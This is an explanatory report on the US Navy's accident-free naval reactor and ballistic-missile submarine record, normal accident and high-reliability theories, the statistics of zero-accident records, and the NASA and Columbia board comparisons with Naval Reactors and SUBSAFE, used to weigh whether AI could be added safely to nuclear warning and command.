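# Naval reactors and ballistic-missile submarines as evidence on whether AI can be added safely to nuclear warning and command

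## Reactors at sea, missile submarines and two theories of accidents

The United States Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since January 1955, when the submarine USS Nautilus first got under way on nuclear power. At the end of 2025 it had 69 nuclear-powered submarines and 12 nuclear-powered aircraft carriers in operation, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes* by Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026). One office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for all of these ships' reactors from design to disposal. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it grew out of a small group of naval officers and civilians who went to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 to study whether a reactor could drive a ship. Hyman Rickover, then a captain and later an admiral, came to lead the group and ran the programme for more than thirty years.

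Fourteen of the submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles. On these, the Navy must guard against two different dangers, a reactor meltdown and a missile launch made by mistake or without permission. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Since the 1980s, people who study accidents have argued over whether good organization can keep dangerous technology safe indefinitely, or whether some technologies will eventually have accidents however well they are managed. The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence, which armed forces are considering for the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and transmit the order to respond. The seventy years in which disciplined crews have managed naval reactors may suggest that disciplined staffs could manage AI as well.

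### How a reactor drives a submarine

All US naval reactors are pressurized-water reactors. Uranium atoms split in the core and give off heat. Pumps push water through the core in a closed, welded loop, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The hot water then flows through a steam generator, where its heat passes through a metal wall and boils water in a separate loop at lower pressure. The steam spins the turbines that turn the propeller and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generator. The water in the two loops never mixes, which keeps radioactive particles out of the turbines. None of this needs air, so food is the main limit on how long a submarine can stay under, according to the handbook of the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), known informally as Naval Reactors.

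The danger in a naval reactor is heat. The core cannot explode like a bomb, but splitting uranium leaves behind radioactive fragments, called fission products, that keep giving off heat after the operators shut the reactor down. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel can melt. According to Mueller and colleagues, radioactive material could escape only if the fuel melted and the welded boundary around the reactor system also ruptured.

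Designers have guarded against that in several ways. The U.S. Government's *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety*, which deals with ships visiting Japan, lists four barriers between the fission products and the sea: the solid metal fuel, the welded loop, the reactor compartment and the hull. Cooling after shutdown does not depend on electric power, because rising warm water and sinking cool water are enough to keep water moving past the core. As a last resort, the crew can bring seawater aboard. Naval reactors are also small, and the largest has less than a fifth of the rated power of a large commercial plant.

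A submarine can sink without having a reactor accident in this sense. The Navy does not count the loss of USS Thresher in 1963 or of USS Scorpion in 1968 as a reactor accident.

### A missile submarine on patrol

A ballistic-missile submarine, or SSBN, exists only to stay hidden with its missiles ready. Unlike attack submarines, which hunt ships and gather intelligence, it avoids other vessels. This deters attack because an enemy who cannot find the submarines cannot destroy them in a surprise attack, and so cannot expect to escape retaliation. For this reason the Navy regards them as the most survivable part of the US nuclear force, ahead of bombers and land-based missiles in silos.

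The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Submarines* (2025) describes the routine of the 14 Ohio-class submarines. Each carries up to 20 Trident missiles and a crew of 159, and on average spends 77 days at sea, then 35 in port for maintenance. Two full crews, Blue and Gold, alternate on each boat, so the boat spends more time at sea than either crew does. A new class, the Columbia, is due to start replacing the Ohios around 2030.

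Aboard ship, Naval Reactors is responsible only for the propulsion plant. Other parts of the Navy are responsible for the missiles, and an order to fire them would come through a separate chain of command that starts far from the ship.

### From sensor to submarine

US officials call the whole apparatus NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It has more than 250 components, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain why people often describe it as a patchwork: the services added pieces over decades and nobody designed the whole. The part that matters for accidents is warning and command, meaning the sensors, analysts, communications and decision-makers that detect a possible nuclear attack and transmit orders. In a crisis it would work roughly in this order:

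1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and radars on the ground then track the missile along its path. The system relies on what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains under the official name "dual phenomenology": two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A fault or a trick of the light that fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment.
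2. Analysts judge whether the signals amount to an attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and US space operators lead this work. The Nautilus Institute, in its reading of a partly censored military instruction, found that the doctrine for warning forces in a particular region accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time.
3. If the warning points to an attack, or merely to something anomalous, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes. The U.S. Department of Defense lists the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior field commanders among those whose advice the President will consider.
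4. The President decides alone. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the written form of this "sole authority" to a National Security Council paper of 1948. Advisers may argue, but they do not share the decision, and their duty is then to pass on the order.
5. Command posts send the decision out as an Emergency Action Message, a short coded order. Aircraft of the E-6B type can relay it to submarines at sea.
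6. Officers aboard the submarine decode the message and authenticate it, which means comparing its codes with sealed ones that they carry. A match shows that the order came from someone entitled to give it. Only then does the crew prepare to fire.

An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach the United States, and everything from the first infrared signal to the President's decision may have to happen in that time. The submarine's crew takes no part in these steps. It can verify that an order is genuine but cannot check whether the warning that led to it was correct.

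AI could sort sensor signals from noise, estimate for the analysts how likely it is that a pattern means an attack, draw up options for the conference, or find a working route for the order through a damaged network. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for a workshop on AI in these systems, concentrates on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (revising the target plan as events unfold). The official US policy of keeping a "human in the loop" does not rule out such tools, since a human can take a machine's advice and still make the decision.

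Much of the nuclear enterprise already runs on automation, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, but the older software follows if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. When it gives a strange answer, somebody can find the rule responsible. A machine-learned model learns its behaviour from data and stores it in a very large number of numerical settings that no engineer chose one by one. Opaque AI decision support is a model of this sort whose assessments or recommendations neither its users nor its makers can fully trace to reasons. It may supply a fluent explanation with its answer, but that explanation may have little to do with how the model reached it.

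Horowitz and colleagues see benefits in automation, including more time for leaders in a crisis. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He was more interested in how the parts of a system fit together than in the culprits that accident inquiries often identify, such as an operator who misread a gauge or a valve that stuck. He singled out two properties of systems, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* before criticizing the theory.

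Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand. Suppose a dishwasher leaks on the third floor of a block of flats, and the water runs down inside a wall into the box that powers the lock on the street door. Residents stuck outside check their keys and the lock, but they don't think of the dishwasher because it was never meant to affect the door.

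Tight coupling means that one event quickly causes the next, with little time or slack to intervene. For example, if cars are driving nose to tail at motorway speed and one driver brakes, the tenth car back can crash before its driver knows why. With a hundred metres between cars, the same braking delays everyone by a few seconds.

A system can have one property without the other. In Perrow's scheme, a university is complex but loosely coupled, so it has many muddles but usually has time to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Normal accident theory is Perrow's claim that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent. Several small failures, each harmless alone, combine in a way no designer thought of, and the damage spreads faster than the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow calls these accidents "normal"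 because they result from the system's own structure, however careful the staff, not because they are frequent.

On this view, adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Extra devices can also encourage people to take more risks. Perrow concluded that society should not build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

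### The Berkeley studies

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach and studied organizations that had every opportunity to fail but had not. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, chose flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's power grid. (*Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's later history of the project, gives the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case.) The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced much the same challenges. The researchers then relied on intensive case studies, because they had found formal interviews and questionnaires of little value when nobody yet knew enough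 about the organizations to ask good questions.

The carriers were the most puzzling. Air traffic control and the grid company relied on long training, stable teams and accumulated experience. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that a carrier has a young and largely inexperienced crew, loses half its officers every year and must rebuild its working organization from scratch about every eighteen months. Carriers still launched and landed aircraft very well at high tempo.

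This work led to the idea of the high-reliability organization, one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The term also covers the research tradition that studies such organizations. Roberts offered a rough test, by which an organization qualifies if it has avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when one was possible. On a carrier, every landing might count as one such occasion.

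Rochlin later drew up a fuller set of criteria. The organization must be reliable to keep its licence to operate, but it must also perform at a high level, so it cannot easily trade some safety for more output. It must manage complex technology in real time. It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". If its safety or service slips, outsiders notice and complain almost at once.

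The founders gave overlapping explanations of how such organizations manage it. La Porte, writing with Paula Consolini, stressed leaders who rank safety alongside performance as a goal, agreement on both goals at every level, and a habit of learning from near misses as well as accidents. Weick stressed a "culture of reliability", in which people share assumptions so thoroughly that the organization can let them act on their own judgment and still be centralized. Rochlin stressed redundancy, both in backup equipment and in people who check each other, as on the carriers, where one sailor did a task while another watched.

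Roberts adds continuous training and the use of several channels for safety-critical information. The nuclear-powered carriers of the time had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to sound-powered phones. She also lists deference to expertise, which means that rank determines who makes decisions in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem decides.

The two schools disagree most clearly about redundancy, which Rochlin saw as protection and Perrow saw as another source of accidents. They also disagree about the cases, since critics such as Dulac and colleagues deny that aircraft carriers and air traffic control were complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

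### The always/never demand

Nuclear forces have to meet a requirement that the Berkeley organizations did not face, which Cortino and Murphy call by its usual name, "always/never". The forces must always be able to launch when the President orders it, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without that order, whether through accident or disobedience.

The two halves conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer from launching may also stop a loyal one after an attack has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code. A submarine crew authorized to fire on its own judgment would be very hard to stop from retaliating, but it could also start a war. Warning systems have the same problem, because raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but may leave a real attack unreported until too late.

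Reactor operators have one advantage, because a reactor is nearly always safer shut down and cooled than running, although a submerged submarine loses its propulsion when the reactor shuts down. Warning and command has no such safe state, because holding back during a real attack violates the "always" half of the demand.

### Why the submarines became counterexamples

A nuclear power plant prompted Perrow's theory, and a submarine seems riskier still, because its reactor operates in a cramped hull, under combat conditions, with the crew sleeping close by. Yet Naval Reactors counts more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year) without a reactor accident. That record is an obvious example for anyone arguing that good organization can prevent accidents that a system's structure makes likely.

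Officials have often praised the naval reactor program's record. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2020) reprints a 1998 statement by General Henry Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calling the record "absolutely flawless". It also reprints testimony that Ron O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service gave to a House committee in 2014. O'Rourke credited the structure of the office that runs the program: a clear mission, total responsibility for it, a director with high rank and a long term, and a staff that fully understands the technology it buys. He also credited working habits such as strict quality control, adherence to procedure, careful selection and constant training.

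In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, proposed the office as a model for the rest of the Department of Energy. Krahn contrasted the department's "management oversight" of its contractors with the "technical direction" that Naval Reactors gives, which requires headquarters engineers as good as the contractors' best.

Missile submarines came into the argument by extension, since their reactors come from the same programme and their operators from the same schools. They also carry a second hazard, nuclear missiles, and in more than sixty years of patrols no US crew is known to have fired one without an order. Because they are already the last link in the chain of warning and command, they are a more tempting precedent for AI in that chain than an airport control tower would be.

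The founding Berkeley studies did not cover naval reactors or missile submarines. The carriers that Roberts and her colleagues boarded were nuclear-powered, but the researchers went to watch the flight deck.

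## What the accident-free record counts and what it can prove

Naval Reactors publishes its record as two running totals, reactor-years and miles. In July 2003 the totals stood at more than 5,400 reactor-years and 128 million miles, according to NASA (2003), which was comparing its own safety practices with the Navy's. By April 2026 the distance had passed 179 million miles, according to *Access anywhere, anytime* by Admiral William Houston (2026), who directs Naval Reactors. The newest reactor-year total, more than 7,700 in August 2025, comes from the programme's standard paragraph about itself. That paragraph appears at the end of *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a profile in The Canadian Record, a Texas newspaper.

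Reactor-years are a better measure of exposure to a reactor accident than distance traveled. Fuel needs cooling for as long as it is hot, whether the ship is crossing an ocean or barely moving, and a missile submarine trying to stay hidden has little reason to travel far.

The missile side of the record is most naturally counted in deterrent patrols. The statistics page in the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's handbook (2025) does not list patrols, but the total can be roughly estimated. Missile submarines currently average 77 days at sea and 35 in port, so each can make about three patrols a year. The Navy had 41 of these submarines in commission at the end of the 1960s and has 14 now, so they have probably made several thousand patrols since 1960.

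### What the Navy means by a reactor accident

The handbook states that "there has never been a reactor accident", nor any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* states that no American vessel has had a reactor accident or a release "that has harmed human health or the environment". Any reactor accident would break the record as the handbook words it. But the department's condition about harm may apply to accidents as well as releases, and if it does, a damaged core that hurt nobody would not break the record. Neither sentence defines "reactor accident".

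The term "reactor accident" is narrow enough to exclude the loss of two submarines. USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, in 8,500 feet of water off New England, with 129 people aboard. USS Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, in more than 10,000 feet. The handbook lists both ships as "Lost at sea" and still reports no reactor accident.

The Navy bases this on samples its expeditions took around the wrecks, most recently in 1998. Mueller and colleagues report that none of the water, sediment or marine life showed any sign of a release from the reactor fuel. The sediment did contain cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that forms when corroded particles pass through a reactor. It came from the ships' coolant systems, so some coolant had escaped, but the highest reading was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. (Scorpion also carried two nuclear torpedoes, but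 the plutonium around the wreck matched ordinary fallout from weapons tests.) The fuel therefore seems to have survived two sinkings, which is good evidence that the fuel is strong but not that the organization could keep a submarine from sinking.

By the same reasoning, the count would leave out a fire or collision that did not damage the reactor, and a reactor fault that the crew caught in time. It could even leave out a sinking caused by a reactor working as designed. If a reactor shut itself down while a submarine was taking on water, the submarine would lose propulsion when it most needed to climb and might sink as a result, but the count of reactor accidents would still be zero.

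Submarine losses should be counted separately. Thresher's loss led the Navy to start SUBSAFE, a programme that covers the hull's integrity and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding (Eccles 2014, *A Culture of Safety*). The Navy lost one nuclear submarine before the programme began and one after, but the rate of loss was much lower afterwards. The service dates in the handbook add up to roughly 75 submarine-years before Thresher sank and more than 5,000 since.

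The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SUBSAFE. The "before" period ends when it does because Thresher sank, so it necessarily includes a loss, which makes the early rate look worse. Designs and crews also matured over the same decades. Scorpion entered service in 1960, before SUBSAFE existed, so its loss is not a clean test of the programme either.

### Who keeps the count

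Naval Reactors keeps the count itself. It also writes and enforces its own safety standards, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Published figures that seem to come from elsewhere usually trace back to the same office. For example, a Naval Reactors official co-signed the NASA report to vouch for its accuracy, and Mueller and colleagues work for the programme, whose director approved their report.

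Outsiders can't easily check the totals, because the published figures disagree. NASA wrote in 2003 that the programme had put 500 reactor cores into operation. The handbook gives 457 as of December 2024, including refuelings, and an anniversary article on the website MilitarySpot gives 562. Perhaps only some of the figures include cores in land-based prototypes. The discrepancy has no bearing on whether a core ever melted.

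Secrecy also makes the record harder to check. Mueller and colleagues' published tables of radioactive waste omit spent fuel and other classified components, and detailed unclassified reports on the two wrecks came out only in 1993. The handbook's statistics page lists years, miles, ships, cores and people trained, but not reactor incidents that stopped short of an accident. The number of those incidents would be the most useful figure for judging how close the programme has come to an accident.

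Some outside checks exist. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reviewed the programme's shore facilities in 1991 and found their procedures for protecting workers and the environment adequate, according to a summary of GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991). That review is 35 years old and did not cover reactors at sea. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) describes a newer GAO audit of submarines, but that audit concerns late repairs and their estimated cost of $3.4 billion rather than reactor safety.

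The annual environmental reports offer a more regular check. The Navy samples the harbours its nuclear ships use and sends at least nine sediment samples a year from each to a Department of Energy laboratory. In 2025 no sediment sample from the US harbours contained detectable cobalt-60. State officials have done their own monitoring and agreed with the Navy. The Environmental Protection Agency also agreed, though its latest harbour reports date from 2005.

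One step in the Navy's reading of these samples is circular. Some sediment contained caesium-137, a fission product. Mueller and colleagues write that it cannot have come from naval reactors because naval fuel retains such products, but an outsider would want to use the samples to test whether the fuel has always done so. Their second reason, that the amounts match the fallout that weapons tests left everywhere, is much better.

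Harbour samples would probably reveal a serious release in port, but they might miss one in mid-ocean and could not reveal a failure that the crew contained. Engineers in Idaho make a more thorough physical check by examining used cores and comparing their condition with what the designers predicted, as Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*. These engineers, too, work for the programme, but a melted core would have been very hard to hide from the many people who have removed, shipped and cut up cores over seventy years. The claim that no core has melted is therefore probably true, but it is less clear how much else has gone wrong, and how often.

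### What zero accidents can prove

If every reactor-year independently carries the same small chance *p* of an accident, the chance of no accidents in *N* reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pN*).

Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give a clean record a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*pN*) equal to 0.05 gives *pN* = 2.996, or about 3. So after *N* trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*N*, which is known as the rule of three.

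| Accident-free reactor-years | 95% upper bound on the rate | What the bound allows in a fleet of 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 (July 2003) | 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year | one accident every 18 years |
| 7,700 (August 2025) | about 1 in 2,570 per reactor-year | one accident about every 26 years |
| 3,000,000 (hypothetical) | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | one accident every 10,000 years |

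Using the Department of Energy's budget-request count of 96 reactor plants changes the current figure from 26 years to about 27. Twenty-two more years without an accident have therefore improved the bound by less than half. To show from the record alone that the accident rate is below one in a million, today's fleet would have to run another 31,000 years without an accident.

The true rate may be far below the bound. If the rate were at the bound, the Navy would have had three accidents on average by now, and only a one-in-twenty chance of having none. But evidence for a rate as low as one in a million has to come from the engineering. Designers can calculate whether rising warm water will cool a core after shutdown, and then test it. The operating record is consistent with such calculations, but it is much too short to confirm them.

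The same arithmetic applies to missiles. If the Navy has completed about 4,000 deterrent patrols, in line with the estimate above, the absence of any unauthorized launch puts the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 1,300 per patrol. Fourteen boats on the average schedule would make about 45 patrols a year, so the bound would allow one such launch roughly every 30 years. The count of launches is beyond dispute, since nobody could conceal the launch of a Trident missile. But no crew has ever received a real order to fire, so the record covers only the "never" half of the always/never demand, and only in peacetime. The patrols also don't test the warning system, because the crews have no part in it.

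All of these bounds assume identical trials, but the Navy's reactors were not identical. By 2003 the 5,400 reactor-years covered 27 plant designs, an average of 200 reactor-years per design, and 200 accident-free reactor-years support a bound of only about 1 in 67. Pooling the designs is reasonable to the extent that they share what keeps them safe, and most share a great deal, including pressurized water and operators from the same schools. But the second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, steamed more than 71,000 miles on a reactor cooled by liquid sodium before the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one, and that record is weak evidence about the reactors at sea today.

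### Opportunities and rates

Reactor-years are at least a sensible denominator for the Navy's record. The high-reliability tradition began with a weaker one, the number of catastrophes avoided, and an organization passed Roberts's test if that number was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization could pass. In most hazardous work a failure is conceivable at every second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization could have a fatal accident every day and still count tens of thousands of avoided failures between accidents.

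They argue that safety comparisons need accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. By that standard, they add, aircraft carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, although carriers are the tradition's best-known success.

The objection holds against the test as Roberts phrased it. It does not apply to Rochlin's later criteria, which describe the demands on an organization rather than count avoided failures, but those criteria provide no number to compare either. A defender of the test could point out that engineers often measure failures per opportunity. For a valve that has to open in an emergency, how often it failed to open when needed is more informative than its years in service. Checking the codes on a launch order is a similar task. But the opportunities counted have to be real events that somebody logged, not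 moments when someone can imagine a disaster.

Naval Reactors can answer the objection better than the carriers can, because it publishes both the number of accidents and the time over which it counted them. However, those figures support only the modest bounds in the table.

### A changed system has to earn its own record

An accident-free record is evidence about the system that produced it, including its equipment, procedures and training. If engineers replace a component, the old record still supports a bound of about 3/*N* on the chance of an accident that does not involve the new component, provided that the old component had not been making up for faults elsewhere. For accidents that do involve the new component, *N* is zero and the old record sets no limit.

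How much this matters depends on the change. A replacement valve of the same make has a narrow job and familiar ways of failing, which engineers can test for. But when they retrain a machine-learned model, they cannot tell from its new settings which of its outputs have changed. Rerunning the old tests shows only whether outputs have changed on the cases tested. For statistical purposes, the retrained model has no service record, even if the analyst's screen looks the same as before.

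Operating experience with warning systems also accumulates slowly. The Navy has nearly a hundred reactors, so it adds nearly a hundred reactor-years to its record each year, but the United States has only one national warning system. Showing from experience alone that such a system causes a disaster less than once a century would take 300 years without a disaster. If its operators retrained a model inside it every three months, each version would be in service for only three months. Even if that time passed without a disaster, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 12 disasters a year, which is too high to be useful. Developers can run a model on millions of simulated attacks, but those runs count as trials only to the extent that the simulations resemble a real nuclear attack, and nobody has data from one.

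When Naval Reactors changes a reactor plant, its engineers qualify new instruments and control systems before installing them on a ship, rather than relying on the program's past record. Houston told the senators that past dominance "does not guarantee future success". The engineers are now testing the new electric-drive propulsion system for the Columbia-class missile submarines ashore in Philadelphia.

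A good reply in defence of the naval model is that the record belongs to the organization, not to any one reactor. The office has introduced a series of plant designs and trained more than 150,000 officers and sailors, so its crews and machines have changed many times. NASA described how operating experience feeds into the technical requirements for the next design. Houston described a recent case in which the programme refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines with cores that had been in storage for decades, after nearly 15 years without refuelling any of that class. If the office can absorb changes like these, perhaps a similar office could absorb AI.

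This claim is about how well an organization introduces new things, so the relevant count is the number of new designs rather than reactor-years. Twenty-seven plant designs without an accident give an upper bound of about one in ten for the chance that the next design will lead to one. All 27 were also reactors, which the office's engineers could specify in writing and check part by part.

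## Outside audits of technical authority and certification

The claim that Naval Reactors can absorb new technology depends on how its engineers decide what is safe to install. The most detailed public description of that process comes from NASA. In July 2002 its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Secretary of the Navy, proposed a study of how the Navy keeps submarines safe, and a joint team began work in August. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The study then became part of a larger argument about what NASA should change.

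### How NASA and the Columbia board made their comparisons

The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange was a search for good practice, not an audit. Its first report, NASA (2002), mainly covers SUBSAFE. The team spent about three months on it, visited a private and a government shipyard, and watched Navy auditors at work in Groton, Connecticut, for a week. The second, NASA (2003), covers Naval Reactors and relies on much less contact. Its listed events total about 25 hours over five days, including a three-hour seminar. By comparison, GAO's review of Naval Reactors' shore facilities lasted 14 months, with free access to staff and records.

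The Navy was involved in both reports. Its staff checked the first for accuracy and "in many cases offered clarifying text". Storm Kauffman, who signed the second for Naval Reactors, ran the reactor safety section whose independence the report describes. These signatures cover the descriptions and comparisons, while the recommendations are the NASA team's alone. The reports are therefore good evidence of the Navy's rules, but weaker evidence of how consistently people follow them.

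NASA also graded reviewers' independence on a scale from zero, for checks inside a project, to five, for a body such as GAO that another organization pays and directs. Naval Reactors' safety director scored two and the SUBSAFE safety office three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors and reviews each new class of naval reactor, scored four. The NASA team warned that the most independent reviewers often know least about the subject. This applied to the team too, since it had no stake in the Navy's reputation but relied on the Navy to show it what to examine.

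The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its report in August 2003. Chapter 7 compares NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and a company that checks rockets for the Air Force. The board was investigating NASA and used the Navy programmes as examples of better practice, so it had little reason to search them for faults, and its evidence about them is much weaker than its evidence about NASA.

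Other outside experts have praised Naval Reactors. In 2002 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, called it "a model program" and noted that its workers received less radiation than workers across the department. But few outsiders know naval reactors well enough to judge them, and some of those who do learned the subject at Naval Reactors. Krahn, for example, moved from there to the board's staff.

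### Naval Reactors and its concurrence rule

An executive order, later written into law, gives the director of Naval Reactors the rank of four-star admiral and an eight-year term, the longest chartered term of any US military post. A normal Navy tour lasts three or four years, so most officers have left the post before the results of their decisions are clear.

The headquarters is small and flat. In 2003 it had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, usually with no more than two levels below them. About 40 people had direct access to the director, counting the heads of field offices and the main contractors. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they had less reason to cut corners to finish early.

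The concurrence rule governs technical decisions. Suppose engineers at one of the programme's two laboratories want to change a pump. As NASA describes the process, it would go like this:

1. The laboratory writes a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. It must include any dissenting opinions and explain why it rejected them.
2. The headquarters engineer responsible for the pump consults colleagues and writes a reply.
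3. The engineer sends copies, known as "tissues", to every section that the change might affect. A pink copy goes to the director, who can put the reply on hold. Anyone who receives a copy can ask for another specialist to join the review.
4. Each reviewing engineer must be satisfied that the change is acceptable in his or her own specialty and also suitable overall.
5. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, those who object write a dissent. The director considers it alongside the proposal and either orders more analysis or decides.
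6. If the reply changes substantially along the way, its author must go back to everyone who has already agreed.

All of this happens on paper, and nobody may authorize an action by email.

The rule makes it hard for a manager to approve a change before the affected specialists have examined it. It also ensures that an unresolved objection reaches the director, who can still overrule it. The safety section has the same say as any other section and no special veto.

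This arrangement only partly fits the usual idea of technical authority, which is that the engineers who set and waive requirements should not answer for cost or schedule. The section heads come close to that, but the director answers for everything. NASA noticed that Naval Reactors was organized more like the space shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, because Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme both settled technical disputes within their own chain of command. Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident, while the shuttle programme had lost two shuttles, so organizational structure alone cannot explain the Navy's record.

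The requirements themselves may explain more. Naval Reactors sets requirements that designers can meet and rarely relaxes them. It requires large safety margins and enough time for operators to respond and catch each other's mistakes. It also limits alarms to those that need a response. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began.

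As a result, NASA judged that a fault in a naval reactor is very unlikely to cause major damage quickly. It considered both the shuttle and the submarine as a whole to be more tightly coupled than the reactor. On this view, the engineers had designed much of the tight coupling out of the reactor, which left time for careful review and open disagreement. Both work best when there is time for them. In nuclear warning, a missile's flight time limits how long people have for review, and the designers of a warning system cannot extend it.

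Naval Reactors also expects managers to look for dissent. If nobody objects to a proposal, the manager in charge must still make sure someone examines it critically. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Rickover wanted important arguments in writing because it makes weaknesses obvious that people miss in conversation.

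The Naval Reactors programme runs a seminar on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, which covers the failed rocket seal and the need for managers to seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people in the programme had taken it by May 2003, when 15 senior NASA managers attended, three and a half months after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. NASA had no regular course of its own on safety-critical decisions. However, the team gave no figures for how many dissents reached the Navy's director or how often they changed a decision.

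### SUBSAFE after Thresher

The Navy never established exactly why USS Thresher sank. It believes a brazed pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray shorted out electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked them. The ship had about 3,000 brazed joints. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14 percent below standard. At that rate, the ship went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

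The Navy had evidence of a serious problem before Thresher sailed, but no rule required anyone to resolve it first. SUBSAFE, which began two months after the sinking, created one. It covers only flooding and recovery from flooding, while other programmes cover fires, weapons and reactors. Because its purpose is narrow, engineers can list every part that matters to it in a boundary book, which identifies the parts subject to the strict rules.

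The programme relies on objective quality evidence, meaning recorded facts from measurement, test or inspection. For example, it accepts the inspection record for a particular weld, but not a foreman's opinion that the welder does good work. Certification depends on these records, so the programme cannot use a valve whose records are missing, even if the valve is sound.

SUBSAFE also divides power among three parties, as Eccles and NASA describe:

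- The programme manager controls the money and the schedule, and can choose only among options that the technical authority accepts.
- The technical authority owns the requirements. In 2003 this was Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose testimony to Congress that October (Sullivan (2003)) explained how the programme worked.
- The safety office audits the work and the records.

A programme manager cannot trade a SUBSAFE requirement for a lower price or an earlier delivery. NASA summed up this protection from budget pressure as "no certification, no submarine". The Navy rarely waives a requirement for a new submarine. For a submarine already in service, the technical authority may accept a departure from a requirement after analysis, sometimes on condition that the submarine stays shallower or slower until the yard fixes the problem.

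The separation between the program managers, the safety office and the technical authority was not complete. In late 2002 one rear admiral, Phil Davis, held two posts, supervising the managers building new submarines and heading the directorate that contained the safety office. Only the technical authority was outside his command.

The programme has also needed correcting. After incidents in the shipyards showed that people were losing their focus on safety, the Navy convened a senior review group from 1986 to 1988. Staffing became a problem in the 1990s. By 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, was losing about 750 engineers a year. It delegated some authority over minor defects to the yards and got permission to hire graduates before their mentors retired. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Technical authority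 requires people who understand the technology well enough to refuse a request, and training them takes years.

### A hull valve from requirement to certificate

A valve that connects the inside of a submarine to the sea is a good example of how SUBSAFE works. On a new ship, the process that NASA describes would run roughly as follows:

1. **Requirement.** Designers list the valve in the boundary book because its failure could flood the ship. The technical authority's rules fix its material, how the manufacturer must make it and which tests it must pass.
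2. **Purchase.** The contract passes those rules on to the supplier, whose work the shipbuilder audits. When the valve arrives, inspectors check that it is made of the right material and carries the right markings.
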